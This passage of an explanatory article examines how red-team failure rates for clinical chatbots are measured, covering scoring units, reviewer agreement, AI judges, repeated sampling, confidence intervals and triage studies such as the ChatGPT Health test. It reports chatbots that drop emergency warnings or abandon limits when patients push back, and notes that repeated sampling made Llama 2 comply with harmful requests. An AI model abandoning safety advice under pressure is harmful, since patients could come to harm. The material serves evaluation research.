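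Polaris belongs to Hippocratic AI, whose chief executive, Munjal Shah, said that the company had hired the clinicians to test its own product. No hospital could easily afford a test of this size. The company had a commercial interest in the results, which doesn't make them false, and its own nurses were the first to review the errors that testers flagged. It also fixed errors between versions, so some of the improvement may reflect better handling of the situations that nurses tend to think of when they make test calls, and may not fully carry over to the situations that patients bring. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* now reports a total of more than 725,000 test calls by over 7,500 clinicians.

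The 99.38% can't be compared with the DAS results either. Hippocratic AI measured how often an agent with modest tasks gave correct advice in test calls, whereas DAS looked for any wording that would make a model fail.

### Counting failures

The failure rate depends on what the testers count, even when everyone agrees on which answers were bad. Suppose a red team writes 20 scenarios and runs each one five times, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently on different occasions. In each of the 100 conversations, the chatbot replies six times, and reviewers check the conversation against eight criteria, such as whether the chatbot asks a vomiting patient with type 1 diabetes about her insulin. The reviewers find 18 bad replies and 16 missed criteria, all in 12 conversations from seven scenarios. The failure rate is then 3% of replies (18 of 600), 2% of criteria checks (16 of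 800), 12% of conversations (12 of 100) or 35% of scenarios (7 of 20).

| What the testers count | Failures | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 16 | 800 | 2% |
| Responses | 18 | 600 | 3% |
| Conversations | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| Scenarios in which any run failed | 7 | 20 | 35% |

All four rates are correct, and a company could truthfully advertise the lowest. The rate per response is the easiest to lower without making patients safer. If the chatbot ended each conversation with two extra messages wishing the patient well, the rate would fall from 3% to 2.25%. The rate per scenario tends to rise as testers repeat each scenario more often, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Testers could instead count a scenario as failed only if most of its runs failed. If two scenarios failed three times each, one failed twice and four failed once, that rule would give a rate of 10% instead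 of 35%.

For most purposes, the conversation is the best unit, because a patient has one conversation and acts on it. A developer looking for faults to fix will care more about the scenarios.

Published studies show the same spread, although they compare different models rather than repeated runs of one model. In the Stanford workshop's data, 20.1% of responses were inappropriate, but 47% of prompts drew an inappropriate response from at least one of the four ChatGPT versions, and 3% drew one from all four. Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that 31% of responses were problematic, but 64% of questions drew a problematic response from at least one chatbot, and 4% drew one from all four. So the share of Hartford's conversations with a failure was probably higher than 8.5% if that figure counts individual responses, and probably lower if it counts scenarios that failed in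 any of several runs.

### Deciding what failed

Studies differ in how many reviewers judge each response. At the Stanford workshop, two medically trained reviewers judged each response and a third settled disagreements. Draelos and colleagues used a single physician per question so that they could cover more questions. That physician rated all four chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which, so the comparison between chatbots is reasonably fair. The absolute rates are less certain because they depend on how strict each physician was.

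The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers also changes the result, as it did with the tied cases in Patwardhan and colleagues' study. In another hypothetical example, two physicians review the same 100 conversations and each flags ten as failures, but they agree on only six. The failure rate is 6% if both must flag a conversation and 14% if one flag is enough. If a third physician decides the disputed cases, the rate can fall anywhere from 6% to 14%.

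These two physicians agree on 92 of the 100 conversations, which sounds excellent. But most conversations are fine, and two people who each flagged ten at random would agree on 82 of them on average. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raw agreement is especially misleading when failures are rare, because reviewers can reach 99% by approving everything.

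The antidepressant simulator study addressed this problem. Its reviewers checked whether the simulated patients had stated their medical facts correctly, which they nearly always had. To make the check harder, the researchers replaced some facts with similar but wrong ones, such as diabetes with prediabetes, without telling the reviewers. Over all the facts, the two human reviewers reached a kappa of 0.73, and an AI judge agreed with their settled verdicts at 0.78. On the altered facts alone, the values dropped to 0.30 and 0.24. The reviewers were checking simulated patients' statements, not a chatbot's advice, but the finding is still worrying because safety reviewers need to catch small medical distortions.

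To validate their AI judge, Lim and colleagues had an AI model plant hazardous behaviour in 160 of 240 synthetic conversations. Ten clinicians, each reviewing 24 conversations, caught 95% of the hazardous ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99.9%. The clinicians and the AI judge each wrongly flagged about 16% of the safe ones.

A false alarm rate of 16% is tolerable if a human rechecks every flag, but it distorts a failure rate that comes straight from the judge. A perfectly safe chatbot would appear to fail 16% of the time. Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct for this with a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Pan and colleagues applied to their figures on fabricated and false medical statements:

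true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Lim and colleagues' judge failed 31% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's conversations. If the judge made errors as often as in the validation, the true failure rate would be (0.31 − 0.16) / (0.999 − 0.16), or about 18%. The same correction lowers the small Llama model's rate from 80% to 76%. False alarms therefore inflate the failure rate most for good chatbots, which are the ones a hospital would consider releasing. The correction is rough, since planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, and may have graded its own conversations more leniently.

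Li and colleagues had human reviewers check the 14 Claude Sonnet 4.5 replies that the AI judge, GPT-4o, had flagged as failures, and the reviewers confirmed ten. Rechecking flags removes false alarms but can't find failures the judge missed, so it can only lower the count. Finding missed failures requires people to read some of the conversations the judge passed as well. Li and colleagues did this with a sample of 440 replies. Across flagged and unflagged replies together, the judge was correct in about 78% of cases.

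## What a red-team failure rate measures

PatientGPT failed in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios, a figure specific to that chatbot, the scenarios used, the scoring rule and the testers' level of effort. It doesn't support the conclusion that PatientGPT mishandles about one emergency in twelve.

A red-team failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports two rates for a model that interviews psychiatric patients. The rate was 60.6% on a broad checklist, where leaving out any required part of the history counted as a failure, and 6.2% when the researchers counted only failures to ask about warning signs of acute harm.

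Failure rates also lose their context when people repeat them. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, reports the Stanford workshop's 20.1% as the share of language model responses "in medical contexts" with inappropriate content. A reader could mistake this for the error rate on ordinary medical questions, but the workshop used deliberately difficult prompts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a red-team failure rate as an estimate, much as a survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among future patients. The rate has a clear meaning only if the testers state what counts as a failure, what kinds of request the test items represent, and what the test conditions are. Among the 160 "harmful" prompts of an earlier study, they found harmless ones, including a request for tips on adult dating apps.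 The study had counted helpful answers to these prompts as safety failures. The same error could occur in a triage test if the "high-risk" set includes a patient who can safely stay at home. Hartford has not disclosed its set, so outsiders can't rule this out.

The chance that a patient gets a dangerous answer also depends on how often each type of scenario comes up in real use, so even a well-specified failure rate doesn't measure that chance.

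### Low rates and weak testing

Adam Rodman argues that a very low failure rate suggests weak testing. This is somewhat persuasive when the team is searching for failures, because searchers change their approach after an unsuccessful attempt and concentrate on areas where the chatbot looks weak. If they still find almost no failures, the chatbot may be unusually robust, but they may also have run out of ideas or time.

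The argument fails when testers write the scenarios in advance and run each one a set number of times, because nobody is searching for failures and a better chatbot should fail less. Lazy testing can't explain GPT-5's very low failure rate in Li and colleagues' test, because a small Llama model failed 34 times as often on the same dialogues. A fixed set can be too easy, but testers can check this with little effort by running an older or weaker chatbot through it.

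For a search, Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a reference model that has the flaw in question. A hospital could give its red team a version of the chatbot from which a developer has removed the rule about vomiting patients with type 1 diabetes. If the team usually finds that flaw, not finding it in the real chatbot is good evidence that it isn't there. The hospital also needs to know how often the team reports a failure in an acceptable chatbot. In Kaur's made-up example, a search reports a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a search that reports none cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the search reports a failure in 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by only a third.

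A high failure rate therefore doesn't prove that the testing was good either. The rewriting attacks of Pan and colleagues defeated every model on most of its questions, and such a high success rate does little to show which model is safe. Palmer doesn't report whether Hartford's team searched for failures or used a fixed list, so Rodman's remark may not apply to the 8.5%. His rule also can't always hold, because if a low rate always meant weak testing, no result could count in a chatbot's favour.

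### The effect of repeated attempts

Suppose the chatbot mishandles vomiting patients with type 1 diabetes in 2% of conversations. A single test conversation will almost certainly miss the problem. If p is the chance of failure in one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 2% and k at 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

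| Chance of failure per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | almost 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found that unequal numbers of tries lay behind a published claim that one jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, was far better than another. The new method succeeded on 89% of requests and the established one on 31%, but the new method used 392 tries per request, while the established one produced a single final answer. Even if each try has only a 1% chance of success, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success.

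They then tested repetition alone by sending Llama 2, a 2023 model, 160 plain requests 50 times each, with its randomness setting turned up. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88%. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the success credited to clever jailbreaks may have come from repeated attempts.

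An average failure rate per attempt isn't enough to predict how many scenarios will fail when each is attempted repeatedly. A chatbot tested on 100 scenarios might fail 2% of attempts on average. If every scenario fails 2% of the time, about 64 of them will fail at least once in 50 attempts each. If two scenarios always fail and the other 98 never do, only two will. A developer would much prefer the second pattern, because two definite faults are easier to repair than slight unreliability everywhere.

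Too few attempts per prompt also mislead. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) put about 225 safety prompts to four models three times each. No failure occurred in 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model. With 20 to 100 repetitions, many prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally, and for most prompts the estimate settled only after 20 to 50. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing underestimates risk. This is true of most individual prompts that fail only occasionally, but not of an average over many prompts, because one failure in three attempts counts as a rate of 33% and makes up for the failures missed elsewhere. A hospital that wants an overall rate should therefore write more scenarios, but it has to repeat a particular scenario before calling it safe.

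A model's medical answers also vary between attempts. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) collected ten answers from each model to each of 60 clinical cases. When the researchers scored each model by the worst of its ten answers, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B lost two-thirds of their scores. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, lost about a third, less than the others.

Patients as a group also make repeated attempts, without meaning to. In the earlier example, each patient faces a 2% risk, but a chatbot that talks to 50 such patients has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

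### How much of the rate is chance

A 95% confidence interval accounts for chance by giving a range of true failure rates that are reasonably compatible with the test result. The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate, which works badly when failures are rare. For one failure in 47 scenarios, the interval is −2% to 6%. For no failures, it shrinks to just 0%, which wrongly implies that the chatbot can never fail.

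*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) sets out an alternative that avoids both problems, the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p̂ in n independent scenarios, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The difference can be considerable in small tests. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a model detects 88% of 30 positive cases. The textbook interval runs from 76% to almost 100%, and the Wilson interval from 72% to 96%.

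Palmer doesn't give the number of scenarios behind Hartford's 8.5%, so the denominators in this table are only illustrations.

| Failures and scenarios (illustrations) | Failure rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 47 | 8.5% | 3.4% to 19.9% |
| 17 of 200 | 8.5% | 5.4% to 13.2% |
| 170 of 2,000 | 8.5% | 7.4% to 9.8% |

With only 47 scenarios, the true rate on scenarios of this kind could plausibly be one in thirty or one in five.

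These intervals are too narrow if the testers ran each scenario several times or reworded it slightly, because such conversations tend to fail together. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 200 conversations came from 40 scenarios run five times each, and ρ was 0.5, the divisor would be 3. The test would then give as much information as about 67 independent conversations, and the interval around 8.5% would widen to roughly 4% to 18%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers statistical models that represent the correlation directly.

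Developers don't always publish enough for outsiders to make such a correction. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, a 2023 model, gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts rather than responses. Kaur notes that users receive individual responses, and nobody can work out from this count what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

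### After a repair

Developers usually repair the failures that a red team finds and then test again. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp chatbots this way, one supporting hearing care in South Africa, one coaching women with diabetes in Kenya, and one screening people in India for a breathing rehabilitation programme. An AI model played the patients in conversations of up to ten turns. The chatbots often recognised an emergency but withdrew their advice when the patient played down the symptoms. In one scenario, a woman 18 weeks pregnant reported bleeding to the Kenyan chatbot but suggested that it came from sex and had stopped. The chatbot withdrew its warning and told her that light spotting was usually not a problem. Before the repairs, it kept to its advice in only two of the nine scenarios in which patients played down their symptoms, and afterwards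 it did so in all nine.

Real patients would probably see some of this improvement, but the figures can't show how much. Between the first and last rounds, the number of Kenyan scenarios grew from 15 to 55 and the scoring criteria changed. In the early rounds, a fault in the test setup also let the chatbot confuse one simulated patient with the previous one. In South Africa, the clinical safety score fell slightly as the researchers added harder scenarios. One of the repairs there was incomplete. When a parent described possible meningitis, the repaired chatbot refused seven times to say that the child could wait until morning. It would have passed a criterion that checked only for false reassurance, but it never recommended anything more urgent than a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

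A failure rate can also fall after a repair that does nothing. Suppose a scenario fails 20% of the time and the developers work on it because it happened to fail once. Even if their repair has no effect, the scenario has an 80% chance of passing a single retest. Testers can avoid mistaking this for an improvement by rerunning the old version alongside the new one, several times per scenario.

Reusing scenarios also lets developers fit the chatbot to them. An instruction that bleeding at 18 weeks is an emergency fixes that scenario, but may do nothing for a patient with a different emergency who makes the same excuses. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about fixed sets of prompts, which become less useful for testing models once developers train on them. Pan and colleagues found a possible sign of fitting when they changed one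 instruction in a set of medical exam questions, telling 16 models that more than one answer could be correct instead of only one. The median score fell only from 86% to 80%, but the scores of three models dropped by more than 35%. The new instruction also makes the questions a little harder, so fitting may be only part of the explanation.

A retest on held-out scenarios, which the developers have never seen, gives a fairer result. Clinicians who haven't seen the repairs write new cases to the same specification. Testers run both versions of the chatbot on them, because the new cases may be easier than the originals. Suppose failures fall from 17 to 2 on the 200 original scenarios, but on 200 new ones the old version fails 16 and the repaired version 11. Most of the drop on the original scenarios then comes from luck and from fitting the repairs to those scenarios. The drop from 16 to 11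 is a better estimate of what the repair achieved, though a difference of five failures could itself be chance. Once the developers have used the new failures to make further repairs, they need another new set of scenarios.

Some repairs are more likely to work in unfamiliar scenarios. Mittal and colleagues traced several failures to the software around the language model. One part of it closed the conversation when a patient sent a polite acknowledgement, in one case while the chatbot's concern about a new mother's blood pressure was still unresolved. They changed the software so that it could not close a conversation while an urgent concern was unresolved. This should protect patients in any emergency that the chatbot recognises.

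### Comparing two chatbots

A fair comparison of two versions uses the same scenarios, the same number of attempts and the same scoring. Reviewers shouldn't know which version wrote which answer. In this illustration, the old version fails 17 of 200 scenarios and the new one fails nine:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 181 | 2 |
| **Old version fails** | 10 | 7 |

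The evidence on which version is better comes from the 12 scenarios where their results differ. The old version alone fails ten of these, and the new version alone fails two. If neither version were better, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time (McNemar's test). Treating the results as two unrelated samples would raise the figure to about 10%, because it ignores that both versions faced the same cases. The two scenarios that only the new version fails also need a close look, since the repair may have caused those failures.

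Failure rates from different scenario sets can't be ranked. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's health product under-triaged 52% of emergencies in a test using 60 clinician-written vignettes, each in 16 variations. That rate covers only emergencies and one type of error, while Hartford's 8.5% rate for PatientGPT covers an unspecified set of high-risk scenarios and at least three types of error, so the difference doesn't show that PatientGPT is six times safer.

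The failure rate also depends on which emergencies are tested. ChatGPT Health recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. A set with more strokes and fewer cases of diabetic ketoacidosis would have produced a lower failure rate. To find out which of two chatbots handles emergencies better, testers would have to run both on the same vignettes.

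An AI judge can distort even that comparison if it makes different errors with different chatbots. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The judge wrongly marks more answers as failures for one system and misses more failures in the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

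### What a result can prove

Kaur's July 2026 paper, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test result should change someone's belief about a model. It compares a worrying rate of harmful outputs with an acceptable rate half as high. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the model has the worrying rate change by a factor of

[(1 − worrying rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

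AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If a chatbot's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts with no failures multiply the odds of the higher rate by about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower one. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is weak evidence.

Kaur also asks whether a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, the clean result is stronger if the worrying rate is above about 0.13%, and the single failure is stronger if it is below that. At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, and at 0.5% two or three. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it also counts in the model's favour.

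Kaur then audited eight public test suites by calculation and simulation, using assumed harm rates rather than new tests of models. None was large enough to reliably detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of detecting it ranged from 15% to 59%, and an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. Kaur also compared the wording of two suites with that of 9,089 real chatbot queries. Prompts within the suites were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Without evidence that test prompts resemble real ones, a test that finds no failures does not set an upper limit on how often a chatbot fails in use.

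The same arithmetic applies to clinical tests, but its most pessimistic conclusion mostly doesn't. Kaur is most concerned about harms so rare that no affordable test would encounter them. Few hospital conversations involve emergencies, but a chatbot may fail fairly often in those that do. A red team can write emergency scenarios instead of waiting for emergencies to occur, and it can learn a lot from a few hundred scenarios if the chatbot fails several percent of them.

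Kaur's comparison with half the worrying rate suits a developer claiming an improvement, but a hospital has to decide whether the rate is acceptable at all. Kaur also values a single reproduced failure as proof that a model can produce harmful output. Such proof matters for weapons instructions, but nobody doubts that a clinical chatbot can miss an emergency, and the hospital needs to know how often it does. A hospital can more easily make its test resemble real use, because it can study its patients' messages once a pilot has begun, whereas Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks on AI models.

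The paper's reporting template would be useful in either setting. It includes the exact number of failures and attempts, what counts as one attempt, how often each prompt was repeated, and the result of a positive control. In nine published documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

### Where the rate is useful

The conversations are more useful than the percentage for finding types of failure. Mittal and colleagues found that the chatbots backed down under pressure, and they doubt that satisfaction scores would have shown this, because patients tend to like being told they needn't go to hospital. The rate becomes useful when testers rerun the same scenarios to check a repair or compare the current version with its replacement. Mittal and colleagues recommend rechecking their repairs whenever the underlying language model changes.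 If an update makes the chatbot fail a ketoacidosis scenario it used to pass reliably, the hospital has good reason to delay the update, even if the overall failure rate has fallen.

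## How the severity of the scenarios changes the result

A red team may call a scenario "high-risk" for at least three reasons. The outcome may be grave if the chatbot fails. The case may be hard to recognise, because the usual warning sign is missing or looks harmless. Or the conversation may be adversarial, with a patient who argues, plays down symptoms or keeps asking until the answer changes. Severity, as defined earlier, refers only to the first of these.

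A stroke with a drooping face is dangerous but easy to recognise. A patient who demands antibiotics for a cold makes the conversation adversarial, but little is at stake. The young woman with ketoacidosis can be high-risk in all three senses, because she could die, her vomiting looks like a stomach bug, and she may insist that she caught it from her flatmate.

In the invented example below, one chatbot is tested on three sets of 1,000 scenarios. Its failure rate for each type of scenario is the same in all three sets.

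| Type of scenario | Failure rate | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 1% | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Textbook emergency | 2% | 50 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Emergency with subtle signs | 20% | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Emergency with subtle signs that the patient plays down | 40% | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| **Failures** | | 20 | 20 | 300 |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **2%** | **2%** | **30%** |

Every scenario in sets B and C is an emergency, so a hospital could truthfully call both sets high-risk, but it would report a failure rate of 2% with set B and 30% with set C. Set A also produces a rate of 2%, although nine-tenths of its scenarios are routine questions.

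### The emergencies in the ChatGPT Health study

A similar effect underlies the most widely reported failure rate of 2026. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January, and a team at Mount Sinai led by Ashwin Ramaswamy tested it from 9 to 11 January. The team wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added laboratory results, vital signs or examination findings. Three physicians independently decided how urgently the patient in each of the 60 vignettes needed care: monitoring at home, a doctor within weeks, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or the emergency department now.

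Across the 16 variations of each vignette, the researchers changed the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance. This produced 960 responses.

The 52% under-triage rate mentioned earlier for emergencies comes from only four vignettes, based on two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, half of the 60 vignettes had two acceptable answers, and only these four of the other 30 were emergencies. ChatGPT Health gave 64 responses to the four vignettes and in 33 told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

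After a peer reviewer questioned the small number, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies on 27 January: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

| Emergency | Under-triaged with test results | Under-triaged with symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
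| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and the ketoacidosis error described earlier occurred in only five of 32 responses. The under-triage rate is 52% for these two emergencies and 17% (33 of 192) across all six.

All six conditions can kill, so severity doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is progressing. In several of the ketoacidosis errors, it named the condition correctly but misjudged the urgency, treating normal potassium or the patient's ability to sip fluids as reassuring.

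The 16 variations of each vignette describe the same medical problem, so the 960 responses are not independent tests. A reviewer noted in the study's peer-review file that the variations had little effect on the advice, so the researchers hadn't really tested the product 960 times. The two emergency scenarios, asthma and ketoacidosis, had 32 responses each, and their results imply a correlation of about 0.67 between responses to the same scenario. After the correction for repeated scenarios described earlier, the 64 emergency responses carry about as much information as three independent ones. Two scenarios are too few to estimate the correlation well or to represent emergencies in general.

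The study's abstract also led to a reporting error. It says the most dangerous failures were concentrated in "non-urgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)". Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) told clinicians that the system was most error-prone in these groups and repeated the two percentages. But these are accuracy rates. The supplement gives 35.2% correct for non-urgent cases and 48.4% for emergencies, so the error rates were 64.8% and 51.6%. Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, interpreted the 35% correctly.

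The errors on non-urgent scenarios were all over-triage, since no advice is less urgent than monitoring at home. ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 95% of responses to these scenarios when it had only symptoms and history, and in 34% when it also had test results. The mix of scenarios therefore affects both the number and kind of errors a test can find, and a test with only emergencies can't find over-triage.

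### Reassuring relatives and crisis messages

In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of responses that differed from the baseline advice from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The study reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. The odds ratio is larger than the fourfold rise in the share mainly because the statistical model compares responses within each case.

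The odds ratio also includes changes in both directions. Of the 40 changes, 21 were toward less urgent care, and only three of the 480 responses fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly less often when a relative had played down the symptoms (15 of 112 responses against 20 of 112), a difference that chance could explain. However, one reassuring remark is mild pressure, and the study didn't test a patient who keeps arguing. The study found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care, but the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out an important effect.

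The results on suicide are more worrying. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner linking to the 988 crisis line when a user may be at risk. The researchers tested seven scenarios with suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results, and the banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes. For one patient who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 variations without test results but in none of the 16 that included normal laboratory values, even though such values are no reason to withhold a crisis line.

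Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts support this only weakly. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with a method in mind and in 23 of 96 to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, but all 16 came from one scenario and all 23 from another. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers wrote that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and clinical severity. There is much stronger evidence that the banner appears erratically, which is a serious fault in a safeguard of this kind.

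### The dispute over the 52%

OpenAI welcomed the research but told Pulse that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company continually updates the model. Digital Health Insights reports a more specific objection, that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users add information in response to follow-up questions. The test prompt ruled this out by telling the product to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask for clarification.

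A peer reviewer had raised the same problem and suggested letting the product answer freely. The researchers listed the forced choice as a limitation but didn't test free answers. They replied that their vignettes were complete and clearly written, so the 52% was probably a lower bound on the failure rate with real patients. This is plausible for patients who leave out important symptoms. But a real patient can also answer questions, and ChatGPT Health did worse on ketoacidosis when it had the laboratory results than when it didn't.

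Another reviewer doubted that emergencies mattered much, because people in real danger are more likely to call an ambulance. The researchers answered that the product is free, available at all hours and open to anyone, and that a missed emergency can have severe consequences even if few users have one. Both can be right, since a safety estimate needs to include both the share of users who have an emergency and the severity of the harm if it is missed.

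Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the 60 vignettes without the added variations. They used six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They changed the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately. These are the results for the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes:

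| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One of four letters | 21% |

The same models could therefore look nearly three times as dangerous in one format as in another. In free text, they typically told the patient to be seen today and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their ketones were high. The AI judges had to fit this advice into the four levels, which had no option between "now" and "24 to 48 hours". Whenever the judges marked a free-text answer to a rewritten emergency as under-triage, they had assigned it to the 24-to-48-hour level.

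Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the 52% depends heavily on how it was measured. Their results support this for free-text answers, but ChatGPT Health chose from listed options, so no judge had to interpret its answers. It chose "See a doctor within 24-48 hours" when the next option was "Go to the ER now". The format may have influenced that choice, but the patient would still have received the wrong advice if the physicians' label was right.

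Their criticism of the asthma label is more damaging. The physician who audited their results didn't accept that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. The original researchers cited a raised carbon dioxide level, low oxygen and poor airflow as signs of approaching respiratory failure, but the symptoms-only version kept the emergency label without those measurements. If seeing a doctor within 48 hours were acceptable for asthma, the under-triage rate would drop from 52% to 16% (5 of 32), and all five remaining under-triaged responses would be for ketoacidosis. But this is one physician's view against that of three who agreed closely with one another and worked from published guidelines.

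Another team ran the same test on OpenEvidence, a product for physicians (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*). OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, and every under-triaged case was a version without test results. Because the vignettes were the same, this is fair evidence that OpenEvidence handled these two emergencies better than ChatGPT Health did in January, but it is weak evidence about other emergencies. Mount Sinai plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

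### Signs that are easy to miss

Psychiatric emergencies often can't be confirmed by a measurement. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes on conditions such as psychosis, eating disorders and depression. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly, but justified the delay on the grounds that the patient was not actively suicidal or violent. As in the asthma case, they gave more weight to the absence of one classic sign than to the signs that were present.

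The 95% confidence interval for the low failure rate is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because all 15 chatbots faced the same few groups of vignettes. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, and 763 of the 786 wrong answers at all levels of urgency were over-triage.

Those chatbots received every relevant fact in one long message. Teenagers in distress often reveal less. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the facts emerge during a conversation. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and an AI model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. The simulated teenagers varied in how much they disclosed, whether they accepted help and whether they pushed back when the chatbot set a limit. An AI judge scored each conversation on whichever of 22 safety criteria were relevant.

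The overall failure rate was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when the researchers told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. Failures to discourage emotional dependence on the chatbot fell from 54% to 15%. But failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk, where the teenager never mentions suicide, stayed at 52%, and failures in cases of recent self-harm stayed close to 75%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that the instruction had removed almost half of the danger, although it had almost no effect in two of the most serious situations.

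The written reasoning saved by nine of the chatbots suggests why they struggle with hints. At the start of a conversation, the reasoning left out a warning sign in only 1% of cases, but in 30% it mentioned the sign without treating it as a risk. Even when the reasoning identified a danger, 58% of replies failed if it didn't include all the necessary steps, compared with 66% when it missed the danger altogether.

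Adversarial behaviour had a separate effect. Without the added instruction, pushback from the teenager raised failure rates on diagnosing mental illness, advising on medication and helping with substance misuse by about 10 to 12 percentage points. These criteria mostly concern limits that the chatbot recognised and then abandoned. A red team should report these failures separately from those on indirect suicide risk because they need different fixes. The chatbot must hold to its limits under pushback, and it must get better at recognising indirect signs of suicide risk.

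The absolute rates are high partly because Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. The AI judge's ratings of whether a response was adequate also agreed only moderately with clinicians' ratings, and no teenagers took part. The comparison between criteria is more reliable than the percentages, though the judge may have been stricter on some criteria than on others.

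### Grading how bad a failure is

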